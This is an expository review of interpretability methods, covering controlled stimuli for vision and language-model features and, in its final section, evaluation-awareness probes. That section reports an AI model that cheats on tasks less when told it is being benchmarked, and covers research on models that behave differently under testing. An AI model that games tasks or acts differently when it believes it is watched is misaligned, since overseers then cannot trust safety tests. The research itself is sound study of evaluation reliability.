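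This reverses the 2025 conclusion, but matching the damage may not be the main reason. Jiang and colleagues also replaced the bilateral filter with Gaussian blur, and shuffling with a smooth warp that creates no seams. Before any matching, with each transformation at one strength chosen in a pilot study, ResNet-50 already kept 64 per cent of its accuracy after blurring and 72 per cent after warping. Four of the five CNNs showed the same order. Gaussian blur also weakens edges, so part of its effect may come from lost shape. Jiang and colleagues say that their result depends on the transformations, networks and measurements they used, but it shows that the 2025 ranking is not robust.

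Kim and colleagues object to the scoring as well as the images. A network that identifies the shape in 8 per cent of images and the texture in 2 per cent gets the same shape bias as one with 80 and 20 per cent, although the second is far better at using both. A rise in shape bias may therefore mean only that the network has become worse at identifying texture.

Kim and colleagues built a new test with separate images for each cue and scored shape and texture independently, by how high the network ranked the correct category. Texture made up 49 per cent of ResNet-50's combined score, whereas its texture preference on the 2018 images was 77 per cent. But they chose ten categories with distinctive shapes, such as clocks, and ten with distinctive textures, such as strawberries. Other categories could shift the balance, so the 49 per cent is weak evidence about ImageNet as a whole.

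### The same patches in a different order

Doshi, Konkle and colleagues came closer to changing a single property in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025). They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square patches that form one object in one order and a different object in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. Both pictures have the same colours and the same texture within each patch. Unlike a shuffled photograph, each depicts a whole object.

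A network scores a point only if it classifies both objects correctly. With nine categories, random guessing would succeed on about one pair in 81. A vision transformer trained on category labels scored 24 per cent, while SigLIP, a transformer trained to match images with text, scored 78 per cent. Their ImageNet accuracy was almost the same, at 76 and 75 per cent.

Training on stylised images, which had greatly increased shape decisions in 2018, made little or no difference to this score. *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias* (2023) similarly reports that networks trained this way were no better than a standard CNN at telling intact objects from ones with a disrupted global structure. Stylised training may therefore make networks ignore texture, or use more robust local details, without teaching them much about how an object's parts fit together.

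Reordering the patches also changes which edges meet at the seams, and a network could in principle use that. Doshi and colleagues tested this with BagNets, CNNs that can combine information only within small regions. BagNets scored near chance even though some of those regions straddle the seams, so local clues at the seams are not enough to solve the task.

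## How can text be varied to test a language-model feature?

A computer can lengthen an arc's radius by one pixel and change nothing else about it, but text can't be varied this precisely. Replacing "doctor" with "physician" roughly keeps the meaning, but "physician" is rarer, longer and more formal. There is also no word halfway between "boy" and "boys", so most properties of text can't have a smooth tuning curve.

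Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a feature has an activation at each token. In most current models, that activation can depend on everything earlier in the text, so changing one word can alter the activations for the rest of the passage. The change can also shift positions. If the new word takes two tokens where the old one took one, every later word moves along by one position. The cause of a different activation could therefore be the new word's meaning, its rarity or the shift in position.

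Researchers mostly rely on four tools, each aimed at a different rival explanation.

| Tool | What the experimenter does | Rival explanation it can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal pair | Writes two sentences that differ only in the property under test | The feature responds to topic, length or general style |
| Template with a changing number | Keeps a sentence fixed except for one number | The feature responds to the other words in the sentence |
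| Token insertion | Adds words that excite the feature to text without the property | Those words are enough to activate the feature |
| Paraphrase | Rewrites a text in other words with the same meaning | The feature needs the original wording |

The last two rule out a rival explanation only if the result contradicts it. If a feature fires when the experimenter adds "wait" to a recipe, the result supports the rival explanation.

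The right way to vary the text depends on the claim being tested. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that a control must preserve whatever should stay invariant according to the claim. For example, a feature for the concept of hesitation should still activate when a paraphrase drops the word "wait", but a feature for the word itself should not.

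### From two sentences to four

BLiMP is a collection of minimal pairs in which one sentence obeys a rule of grammar and the other breaks it. The two sentences differ so little that if a model assigns one a higher probability, the gap should reflect the rule. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) uses these pairs, which cover 13 grammatical phenomena, to study SAE features in five language models.

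That reasoning is safer for a model's preference than for a single feature. Suppose a feature gives 1 for "the boys greet" and 8 for "the boys greets". It may detect the grammatical error, or it may detect the word "greets". Two more sentences separate these explanations:

| Feature | The boy greets | The boys greets | The boy greet | The boys greet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects the error | 1 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
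| Detects "greets" | 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

This is a factorial design with the subject's number and the verb's form as its two factors. An agreement error is an interaction between them, since neither word is wrong by itself. The error detector has main effects of zero and an interaction of (8 − 1) − (1 − 8) = 14, while the "greets" detector has no interaction. Averaging over many pairs helps only if each word appears equally often in correct and incorrect sentences.

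*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 32,000 prompts built from ten sentence templates, 40 subject words and 20 distractors (other nouns that could mislead the model), with each noun in singular and plural. Changing the subject's number changes the correct verb. As a control, the experimenters change the distractor's number instead, which alters a noun in the same way but leaves the correct verb unchanged. To control the tokens as well, they keep only examples of equal token length in which corresponding words occupy the same positions. They choose features using one set of templates and words and test them using another.

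### Number units in a recurrent network

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) used templates to help find units for grammatical number in a recurrent network, an older kind of language model that reads one word at a time and updates a memory as it goes. The network had 1,300 units in two layers and had learned to predict the next word in Wikipedia text.

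In "the boy near the cars greets the guy", the network has to remember that "boy" is singular while it reads a plural noun. Lakretz and colleagues filled this template from short lists of words, choosing the lists so that no combination would be nonsensical. They made 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns. The network was right if it gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. They then set each unit to zero in turn and repeated the test. Two units stood out:

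| Start of sentence | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy near the car | 99.2% | Under 10 points lower | Under 10 points lower |
| The boy near the cars | 87.2% | Under 10 points lower | 54.2% |
| The boys near the car | 92.0% | 48.0% | Under 10 points lower |
| The boys near the cars | 99.0% | 78.3% | Under 10 points lower |

Without unit 988, the network could barely choose the correct verb form after "the boy near the cars", a task where guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. Removing unit 776 caused the same difficulty after "the boys near the car". Lakretz and colleagues therefore call 988 the singular unit and 776 the plural unit.

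Sentences with one singular and one plural noun help show whether a unit stores the grammatical number of the subject or of the latest noun. If both nouns are singular, the two kinds of unit look the same. The network has both kinds. Units 776 and 988 keep the subject's number, while ten other units carry the number of the latest noun, and their signal flips when a noun of the other number arrives.

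Natural sentences would have hidden the singular unit's role. On a test set drawn from real text, removing the plural unit lowered accuracy from 93.9 to 75.3 per cent, but removing the singular unit lowered it by less than 10 points, probably because hard cases make up a small share of real text. If one sentence in ten had a singular subject followed by a plural noun, a 33-point drop on those sentences would lower the overall score by only about 3 points.

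Lakretz and colleagues also investigated what determines when the number units hold their information. They looked for units that track syntactic depth, which is roughly how many phrases are still unfinished at each word. Depth usually rises with position in the sentence, so a unit that only counted words could appear to track depth. To separate the two, they sampled words evenly across every combination of depths 3 to 8 and positions 7 to 12. A linear model based on the network's activity still explained 85 per cent of the variance in depth.

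One of the units with the largest weights in that model was 1150. Its activity rises between the subject and the main verb and drops straight afterwards, even when another verb comes between them. Its connections suggest what this activity does. Each memory cell in the network follows the rule

new memory = *f* × old memory + *i* × new content

where *f* and *i* are between 0 and 1. While unit 1150 is active, its connections push *f* towards 1 and *i* towards 0 in both number units, so they keep the subject's number and ignore the nouns that follow. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), a follow-up, describes the syntax units in the same way, as a signal for when to store and release number.

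This is unusually strong evidence for the function of individual units. The templates show what the units respond to, the deletions show that the network depends on them, and the connection weights explain how they work. The property being tested also has a clear definition, and such properties are much harder to find for SAE features in modern models.

### A feature for errors in code

In 2024, researchers trained an SAE with about a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's language models. One feature fired on a short Python program that was meant to add two numbers, "left" and "right", but misspelled "right" as "rihgt". Many descriptions of the feature fit that observation, so the researchers wrote more inputs to distinguish between them.

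| Input | Feature | Explanation it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| The same misspelling in the languages C and Scheme | Fires | A feature for Python |
| The same misspelling in directions written in English | Silent | A feature for typos in general |
| Python code that divides by zero or passes an invalid value | Fires | A feature only for typos in code |

The researchers concluded that the feature represents a broad variety of errors in code. This fit the dataset examples, in which the feature also fired on array overflows and on attempts to add text to a number. When they forced the feature to a high value on a correct program, the model predicted an error message. When they forced it to a strongly negative value on the faulty program, the model predicted the output the program would have produced without the bug.

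The prose test is an imperfect control because moving "rihgt" from a program to a set of directions changes almost all the surrounding text, as well as turning an undefined variable into a harmless typo. A closer control would keep the program and misspell the variable the same way everywhere, so that the code runs. A feature for errors should then not activate, while a feature that responds to odd spellings as well as other faults still should. There were also only a few hand-written inputs, enough to rule out a narrow description of the feature but not to measure how often it misses a bug.

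### Prompts that differ only in a dose

Numbers are the closest thing in text to a smooth scale. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) used them to test directions for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. To find these directions, they had the model write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, with 12 stories per emotion on each of 100 topics. They averaged the model's activations over each emotion's stories, starting at the fiftieth token, and subtracted the average over all emotions to get one direction, or vector, per emotion. Some vectors also responded to things unrelated to emotion, so they collected activations on neutral conversations and removed from the vectors the main directions along which those activations varied.

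A vector made this way might still respond to sad or frightening words. To test this, Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) used prompts such as "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" and changed only X, from safe doses to dangerous ones. The researchers measured each vector at the colon after "Assistant", just before the model's reply. As the dose became life-threatening, activation of the "afraid" vector rose and activation of the "calm" vector fell.

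Several surface explanations can't account for this. The prompts contain no words about fear, and their topic and grammar never change. The colon is the same token every time, so any difference there must have come from earlier in the prompt.

Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the vectors track the meaning of the prompt rather than "surface-level lexical or numerical patterns". The Tylenol prompts alone don't rule out numerical patterns. The vector could respond to any large number, or to an unusual one, since 500 mg is a common dose and 8,000 mg is not. A longer number may also take more tokens, depending on the tokenizer.

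Varying both the number and the context would test this. In "I just walked {X} metres for my back pain", raising X from 500 to 8,000 is harmless, so "afraid" should rise much less if it tracks danger. In "I have {X} months of savings left", larger numbers are reassuring, so "afraid" should fall as X increases. A vector that follows the size of the number would rise in all three prompts.

Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated the study on Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model with public weights. Hong measured "afraid", "happy", "sad" and "calm" on six templates, including one about hours without food. Of the 24 trends, 19 went in the expected direction. By chance, 19 or more would do so only about once in 300 tries, though this figure overstates the evidence because "happy" and "calm" probably move together. Twenty of the 24 trends had a rank correlation above 0.7 or below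 -0.7, so at least one strong trend went the wrong way.

Only the directions of Hong's trends can be compared with the original, because the plotted values run from −1.5 to 2.0 but are labelled "cosine similarity", which can't go above 1. Adding the vectors to the activations also had different effects in the two models. In Claude, vectors associated with liking an activity raised the model's preference for it, whereas in Llama the average effect had the opposite sign. The response to the dose therefore seems to carry over between models better than the vectors' effect on behaviour.

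A separate replication, *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026), built the 171 vectors in Gemma 2 27B and compared them with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. The correlation was 0.72 at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. It was already 0.48 in the token embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represent each token before the model processes any context, so word associations alone supply a good part of the pattern.

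They can't directly explain the dose result, because the colon's embedding doesn't depend on the dose. Hollowell did not repeat that test, but found that most vectors are poorly described as simple word detectors. When a document contained the name of a vector's emotion, the vector peaked on that word only 6.1 per cent of the time. At least 52 per cent of the vectors peaked on tokens that don't express a concept, so reading meaning from the single most active token would be a mistake.

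### Features that seem to detect reasoning

Reasoning can't be varied along a scale the way danger can be by changing a dose. Researchers have usually looked for "reasoning features" by comparing text in which a model works through a problem with text in which it doesn't. These texts differ in much more than reasoning. Worked solutions are full of words like "first", "wait" and "let", and they are often about mathematics.

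Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested the features that this comparison selects. They took 1,000 excerpts from each of two collections of written-out reasoning, one of hard mathematics problems and one of general questions, and compared them with 1,000 excerpts of general text, mostly from the web. Each excerpt was 64 tokens long. They recorded each SAE feature's highest activation in each excerpt and calculated Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between the two average activations divided by the standard deviation within the groups. They kept the 100 features with the highest *d* as candidates.

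The candidates separated the two kinds of text, with an average *d* between 0.68 and 1.04 depending on the model, layer and collection. However, the two reasoning collections produced quite different candidates. In the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the 100 features appeared on both lists for the same layer. If the features detected reasoning in general, the lists should have overlapped more.

For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues then found the tokens that activated it most in the reasoning text and inserted a few into ordinary text. They tried eight methods, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them, or inserting a three-token phrase. They compared 500 altered excerpts with 500 unaltered ones and kept the largest *d* from the eight methods. A feature counted as "token-driven" if this *d* was at least 0.8 and "context-dependent" if it was below 0.2.

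In the main experiments, on Gemma 3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, between 45 and 90 per cent of candidates reached at least 0.2. That range combines strong and weak responses, which differ a lot between models:

| Model | Any response (*d* ≥ 0.2) | Strong response (*d* ≥ 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4B and 12B) | 45–90% | 23–66% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 59–77% | 25–46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67–83% | 26–37% |
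| Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) | 43–56% | 1–8% |

Taking the best of eight methods could inflate these figures only slightly. With 500 excerpts in each group, a *d* of 0.2 is about three standard errors, so fewer than 1 in 100 unresponsive features would reach it by chance in eight attempts. A more serious problem is that the comparison text had no insertions. Three random words at the start of a web page might also disturb a feature, and inserting unrelated tokens into the comparison text would show how much.

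A feature can respond to inserted tokens without those tokens explaining its whole response to reasoning text. For one layer of Gemma 3 12B, the average activation was 417 on ordinary text, 550 after insertion and 558 on reasoning text, so inserting the tokens closed 94 per cent of the gap between ordinary and reasoning text. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so by that measure insertion closed only 36 per cent of the gap. A few very active features probably dominate the averages, and the tokens leave most of the difference unexplained for a typical candidate in that layer.

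### Counterexamples from a language model

For the context-dependent features, no short list of words was enough. Ma and colleagues tested up to 20 of these features from each combination of model, layer and collection, 248 in all, and used the language model Gemini 3 Pro to search for counterexamples. They gave Gemini each feature's top tokens and the reasoning texts that activated it, and Gemini proposed what pattern the feature might detect. It then wrote texts that had the pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrases of the activating texts that kept the reasoning but changed the wording.

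If *M* is the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning text, the thresholds were:

- **False positive:** a text without reasoning that takes the feature above 0.5*M*
- **False negative:** a paraphrase that keeps the feature below a tenth of that, or 0.05*M*

For a feature with a maximum of 100, these are 50 and 5. Gemini wrote five texts of each kind per round and stopped once three of each had worked, or after ten rounds. It then used all the results to judge whether the feature detected reasoning. None of the 248 features passed, nor did any of another 117 from Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2.

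One feature in Gemma 3 4B activated on passages like "First, I should consider the importance of consistency" and on a text about comprehensively stocking an office break room. It did not activate on a plain statement that Jane has 7 stickers, gives away 4 and keeps the difference. Gemini described the feature as a detector of first-person, step-by-step phrasing, which fits all three results.

Other counterexamples are less convincing. One text that Gemini wrote to be free of reasoning begins "To critique this novel effectively, I need to formulate a structured approach", which many people would call planning. One supposed paraphrase replaces a passage about how to choose an answer with the answer itself, that generative AI is advancing rapidly. If the rewrite has removed the deliberation, a reasoning feature *should* stop activating. Since Gemini both wrote the texts and gave the verdicts,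 people who haven't seen the activations should check whether each text contains reasoning.

### Why a sparse model might prefer a cue

Ma and colleagues offer a reason to expect this result. An SAE pays a penalty for every active feature, and a recurring word is cheaper to represent than reasoning that takes a different form each time. In their simplified model, the activation on reasoning text has one part that is always the same, such as the trace of the word "wait", and another that varies across many directions. If *x* is the strength of the activation along one feature's direction and *λ* is the size of the penalty, then the feature's value is

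*z* = max(*x* − *λ*/2, 0)

for positive *x*, and the mirror image for negative *x*. Everything shrinks by *λ*/2, and anything weaker than that disappears.

Suppose the cue has a strength of 1 and the varied part has the same total strength, spread over 100 directions so that each has a typical strength of 0.1. If *λ*/2 is 0.3, the cue's strength falls to 0.7. A varied direction stays above zero only when its original strength is more than three times the typical value. Together, the 100 directions keep about 0.04 per cent of their original energy (the sum of their squared strengths), while the cue keeps 49 per cent.

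This shows that an SAE could lose the reasoning and keep the cue even with a perfect set of directions. However, this result depends on the assumption that the varied part shares no direction across pieces of reasoning. If reasoning also had a stable direction, the same formula would preserve it as easily as the cue. Whether language models have such a direction is the question in dispute, so the formula explains how the failure could happen but adds little evidence that it did.

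### Exceptions and their frequency

A search for counterexamples works well for refuting a universal claim. Three clear exceptions of each kind are enough to refute the claim that a feature always fires on reasoning and never on anything else, but they don't show that the feature is a poor detector. A feature might respond correctly to 90 per cent of the texts written to fool it. Gemini would write 50 such texts over ten rounds, and the chance that at least three would succeed is about 89 per cent.

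The features that Ma and colleagues tested were easier to fool than that. Of the 153 features for which they report search lengths, 75 per cent needed no more than two rounds, so for those features at least three of the first ten texts of each kind worked. That rate is high, but the texts were aimed at a known weakness. It cannot be used to estimate how often a feature would be wrong on ordinary writing, where people may seldom describe a break room in the style of a worked solution. Measuring that would take a random sample of text in which readers had marked the reasoning.

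Ma and colleagues also amplified the top three candidates in one model, and its scores on mathematics and science questions stayed the same or fell. They rightly give this result little weight. One candidate lowered the science score from 37.9 to 13.6 per cent, perhaps only because strong amplification disrupts the model.

Their conclusion covers single features that stood out in a contrast between two kinds of text, and they say that reasoning could instead be spread over many features. This could happen through feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among several narrower features. If an SAE has separate features for subtraction, for elimination and for checking an answer, each would be inactive on most reasoning and fail the paraphrase test, even if at least one of them fired on every example of reasoning. A probe that combines many features could detect reasoning in that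 case, and the same false positives and paraphrases would test it well.

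## Do evaluation-awareness probes detect testing or the look of a test?

Developers run safety tests to predict how a language model will behave in ordinary use. If the model recognises the tests and behaves differently in them, the predictions will be wrong. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gives a recent example but calls it very tentative. Adding one line to a prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark cut the rate at which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated on a task from 34 to 7 per cent. The effect may depend on what the model thinks the test is for. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that telling agents they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them what the test was for changed their success rates substantially, in opposite directions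 depending on whether the stated objective was correct.

Asking a model whether it is in a test is unreliable, because the question suggests one. Researchers have therefore built evaluation-awareness probes, which should give different values depending on whether the model represents a prompt as a test. They usually record activations on benchmark questions and on chat requests, then find a direction that separates the two sets.

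Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built such probes for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct from the difference between its average activations in testing and deployment contexts. They scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random test prompt above a random deployment prompt, so 0.5 is guessing. Their preferred probe scored 0.816 on prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), compared with 0.584 for prompt length alone. They built it from yes and no answers to questions like "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM eval process?", so its training prompts shared a format, while the SAD prompts varied. They noticed that the probe misclassified some users' maths requests as tests when the requests resembled benchmark problems.

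### Crossing context with format

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) used a factorial design to separate a prompt's context (its purpose) from its format (its layout).

| | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | ShareGPT requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Free-form | Opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a test of dialogue reasoning | First messages from ShareGPT, a collection of users' chats |

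The language model DeepSeek-V3 selected requests that suited a benchmark template and rewrote them as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, without mentioning a test.

Length was a confound, since the median benchmark question had 248 characters and the median ShareGPT message 113. Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 length bands and drew an equal number of ShareGPT messages for each band, which gave 1,076 prompts of each kind. Some rewrites also contained an answer that DeepSeek had filled in. A probe classified 55 to 70 per cent of the multiple-choice rewrites as "evaluation" with those answers present and 94 or 95 per cent without them, so the leaked answers had made the effect of format look smaller than it was.

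Devbunova trained two kinds of probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the activations at the last token of each prompt. The standard probe learned only from benchmark questions and ordinary ShareGPT messages, where context and format always go together. The paired probe learned from all four cells. These are the percentages that each called "evaluation" at layer 24:

| Probe | Benchmark questions | MuTual lines | ShareGPT messages | Rewritten ShareGPT |
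|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Paired | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

For the standard probe, the main effect of format is about 97 percentage points and that of context is about 2. For the paired probe, format has an effect of about 3 points and context about 96. The standard probe classified almost none of the ShareGPT messages as "evaluation" when they were rewritten in an academic tone without a benchmark layout, so it responds to layout rather than formality.

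Devbunova counts the 94.5 per cent as errors because the requests came from real users. But a multiple-choice question with four options and no sign of a user looks like a test, and a model could reasonably believe it is one. A probe that read that belief perfectly would then also label the request "evaluation". The result undermines the earlier evidence by showing that the standard training data can't distinguish a format probe from an awareness probe, but it doesn't establish which of the two the standard probe is.

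### Recognising the dataset instead of the context

The paired probe could have achieved its strong results by learning where each prompt came from. All the free-form evaluation prompts are from MuTual. Devbunova used only the first line of each dialogue and calls this an approximation, since the line comes without the reasoning task that makes MuTual a test. It's hard to see how a model could recognize an evaluation from an opening line alone, so the probe's perfect score on these prompts is suspicious. The lines are also shorter than the other prompts, because the length matching covered only the benchmark questions and the ShareGPT messages.

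Devbunova tested the paired probe on a held-out fifth of the prompts, but these came from the same sources as the training prompts. A probe that had learned to label MuTual prompts "evaluation" and DeepSeek's rewrites "deployment" would have scored just as well.

The paired probe did worse on new sources. Neither it nor the standard probe labelled any of 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as "evaluation". We would expect this from a probe that recognises datasets. But the model also may not represent a bare harmful request as a test, in which case "deployment" would be the correct label for what it represents.

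In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models to classify the prompts from Devbunova's four cells. The best reached an AUROC of 0.622, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.491, no better than guessing. Yet the paired probe separates the contexts almost perfectly using that model's activations. The model may represent the context without reporting it, or its activations may reveal a prompt's source without representing its context.

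Relabelling the four cells would help settle this. Group A would contain the benchmark questions and ShareGPT messages, and group B would contain the MuTual lines and rewritten requests, so the groups would correspond to neither context nor format. If a new probe separated these groups as accurately as the paired probe separates contexts, high accuracy on these data would show only that the sources are easy to tell apart. A further test would use conversational test items from a dataset the probe had never seen.

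### Thirty-six ways to announce a test

Another way to control format is to keep the task fixed and change only the text around it. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six framings that present a task as an evaluation, such as a monitored trial or a leaderboard, and six that present it as deployment, such as a private chat or a call from an app. Crossing them gave 36 pairs, each wrapped around identical task text. For each pair in each model, Noël used the difference between the average activations under the two framings as a probe direction.

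The score was the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5 at any layer, measured on 400 SAD prompts. The table shows scores for four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, in billions of parameters (B). Every row uses the monitored trial as the evaluation framing, and only the deployment framing changes.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
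| App sending a request | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who chose the first framing would report that awareness of testing grows with size, while one who chose the last would report that it shrinks. Across all 36 pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative. Two published studies found correlations of opposite sign, both within this range.

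Correlations over four models can easily be noise, so Noël recomputed the trends on separate halves of the 400 prompts. The two sets of 36 slopes correlated at 0.78. The differences between framings are therefore mostly repeatable for these four models, though other models of the same sizes might show different trends. Two more model families, Qwen3 and OLMo-2, also showed both positive and negative correlations.

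The directions also changed with the pair of framings used to compute them. Two directions from the same pair, computed on different tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Directions from different pairs averaged 0.375, an angle of about 68°. Some of those pairs share a framing, which raises the average. Noël attributes 27.3 per cent of the variance in the directions to a part common to all the framings, which implies a cosine of about 0.27 for two pairs that share no framing.

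That is still well above zero, the expected value for random directions in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The 36 directions therefore have something in common, which might be a representation of being evaluated or something simpler, such as references to people who watch or score.

The framings also differ in more than wording. The trial framing warns of "escalated scrutiny", and the agent framing describes a half-finished job, so they differ in agent work as well as testing. Noël's results show that the choice of scenario matters a great deal, but not how much a direction would change if someone paraphrased one scenario.

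The scoring prompts bring back the confound that the identical tasks removed. In SAD, the evaluation prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the deployment prompts are real user requests. A classifier that only counted words separated them with an AUROC of 0.993. Any direction related to multiple-choice format can therefore score well, even if it has nothing to do with testing.

Noël tested how well a meaningless direction would score, using the prompts from one of the published studies. The direction is the average of the differences in activation between paired prompts. Noël reversed a random selection of these differences before averaging, which destroyed any consistent information about evaluation. The resulting directions scored between 70 and 116 per cent of the published values. Picking the best layer and ignoring the sign gives even a random direction many chances to score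 well, so the right baseline is well above zero.

### Why more questions don't help

A researcher who tests one framing usually wants to draw a conclusion about all the ways of announcing a test. With a sample of one, the result may depend on which framing the researcher picked. Statisticians call wording a random effect when they treat the wordings tested as a sample from a larger population, and a fixed effect when they care only about those particular wordings. Noël traces the warning against confusing the two to a 1973 paper by Herbert Clark, who called the mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy.

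Suppose that model A scores 6 points higher than model B when averaged over all possible wordings. The gap varies with a standard deviation of 6 points from one wording to another and 20 points from one question to another. With *k* wordings, each used with the same *n* questions, the standard error of the measured gap is:

√(6²/*k* + 20²/*n*)

If the errors follow a normal distribution, this gives:

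| Wordings | Questions | Standard error | Chance of ranking the models wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 6.3 | 17% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 6.0 | 16% |
| 9 | 100 | 2.8 | 2% |
| 36 | 100 | 2.2 | 0.4% |

Using nine wordings helps far more than using a hundred times as many questions, which barely helps because every question has the same wording and so the same error. The error comes from wordings that favour one model, which is an interaction between wording and model. A wording that raised both models' scores equally would leave the gap between them unchanged.

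Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for tests of people, extends this calculation to every choice in a measurement. It divides the variance in the scores among those choices and their interactions, then calculates how reliable a different design would be. For *k* wordings and *n* blocks of questions, Noël uses:

reliability = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘw/*k* + σ²ₘᵢ/*n* + σ²ᵣ/(*kn*))

Here σ²ₘ is the variance between models, σ²ₘw is the interaction of model and wording, σ²ₘᵢ is the interaction of model and question block, and σ²ᵣ is the remaining variance. Reliability is 1 if the measured differences between models are all real and 0 if none are.

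In the four Qwen2.5 models, differences between models accounted for 0.8 per cent of the variance in the score, and the interaction between model and wording was 13.4 times as large as that between model and question. A design with one wording had a reliability of 0.018. Unlimited questions would raise this to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541, still below the 0.80 that researchers often aim for. Noël estimates that about nine wordings would reach 0.80 if models differ as much as the published scores suggest.

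Even a perfect measure would give a figure as low as 0.8 per cent if the four models were almost equally aware of testing. The figure also comes from only one family of models. Reliability ranged from 0.012 to 0.263 across the three families, so the exact figures don't carry over from one family to another. In all three, however, the interaction of model and wording was larger than that of model and question, and this comparison is what matters for choosing between more wordings and more questions.

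### Evidence from matched pairs

Neither critic concludes that models fail to recognise tests. Devbunova writes, "We do not claim that evaluation awareness is absent from model representations." Noël describes the result as "a claim about an estimator, not about whether models represent being evaluated". Other studies give some reason to think that models do represent being evaluated.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built probes from 16 matched pairs of prompts. Each pair gives the same task once with "You are talking to a real user" and once with "You are talking to an AI evaluator". In six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, the probe at the best layer had an AUROC above 0.7. These probes are better evidence than probes trained on benchmarks and chats, because format can't explain the direction they learned. But the test prompts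 came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and MASK, an honesty benchmark, so format and source could still have helped the probes separate them. All 16 pairs also use much the same framing, so Noël's objection still applies.

Nayan and colleagues tried to rule out format as an explanation by rewriting SAD prompts. Probes trained on the original prompts kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on the rewritten ones, even as the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 57.5 to 33.8 per cent. The probes therefore don't depend on the exact wording, but they may detect a prompt's source, since a rewritten question about the model's situation still differs in subject from a rewritten user request.

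Steering experiments test whether these directions affect what a model does. Heidari and colleagues added their directions to the activations while the models wrote, which increased the models' talk of being in a test by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Nayan and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at three layers and raised or lowered the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, while random directions had no such effect. So the direction influences behaviour, whatever it represents. Steering towards "evaluation" made the model less safe, whereas a model that behaves well only in tests would be expected to become safer.

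### A model trained to mark tests

All these studies label prompts by their source or framing, but they need labels for what the model believed. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it believes a prompt is an evaluation. They then changed the information about the model's situation in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the question. The table gives the share of answers with the mark.

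| System prompt | MMLU | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Says this is an evaluation | 99.9% | 94.3% |
| Doesn't say | 99.7% | 5.0% |
| Says this is not an evaluation | 0.1% | 0.0% |

When the model isn't told whether it is being tested, it relies heavily on format, marking nearly all exam-style questions as tests but few harmful requests. The mark depends on more than format, though, since one statement about whether the model is being tested almost eliminates it from the same MMLU questions. Format is therefore a confound for the researcher, but it is also evidence the model uses, so a good awareness probe should respond to it when the model has nothing else to go on.

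Donnelly and colleagues used the mark to test ten probes across four sets of prompts. Four of the probes, made by contrasting evaluation and deployment prompts, had median AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56, about as good as guessing. The best of the ten, trained on reasoning in which the model mentioned being tested, reached 0.661. One of the contrastive probes scored 0.931 on the benchmark BBH, but every BBH prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the mark with an AUROC of 0.973.

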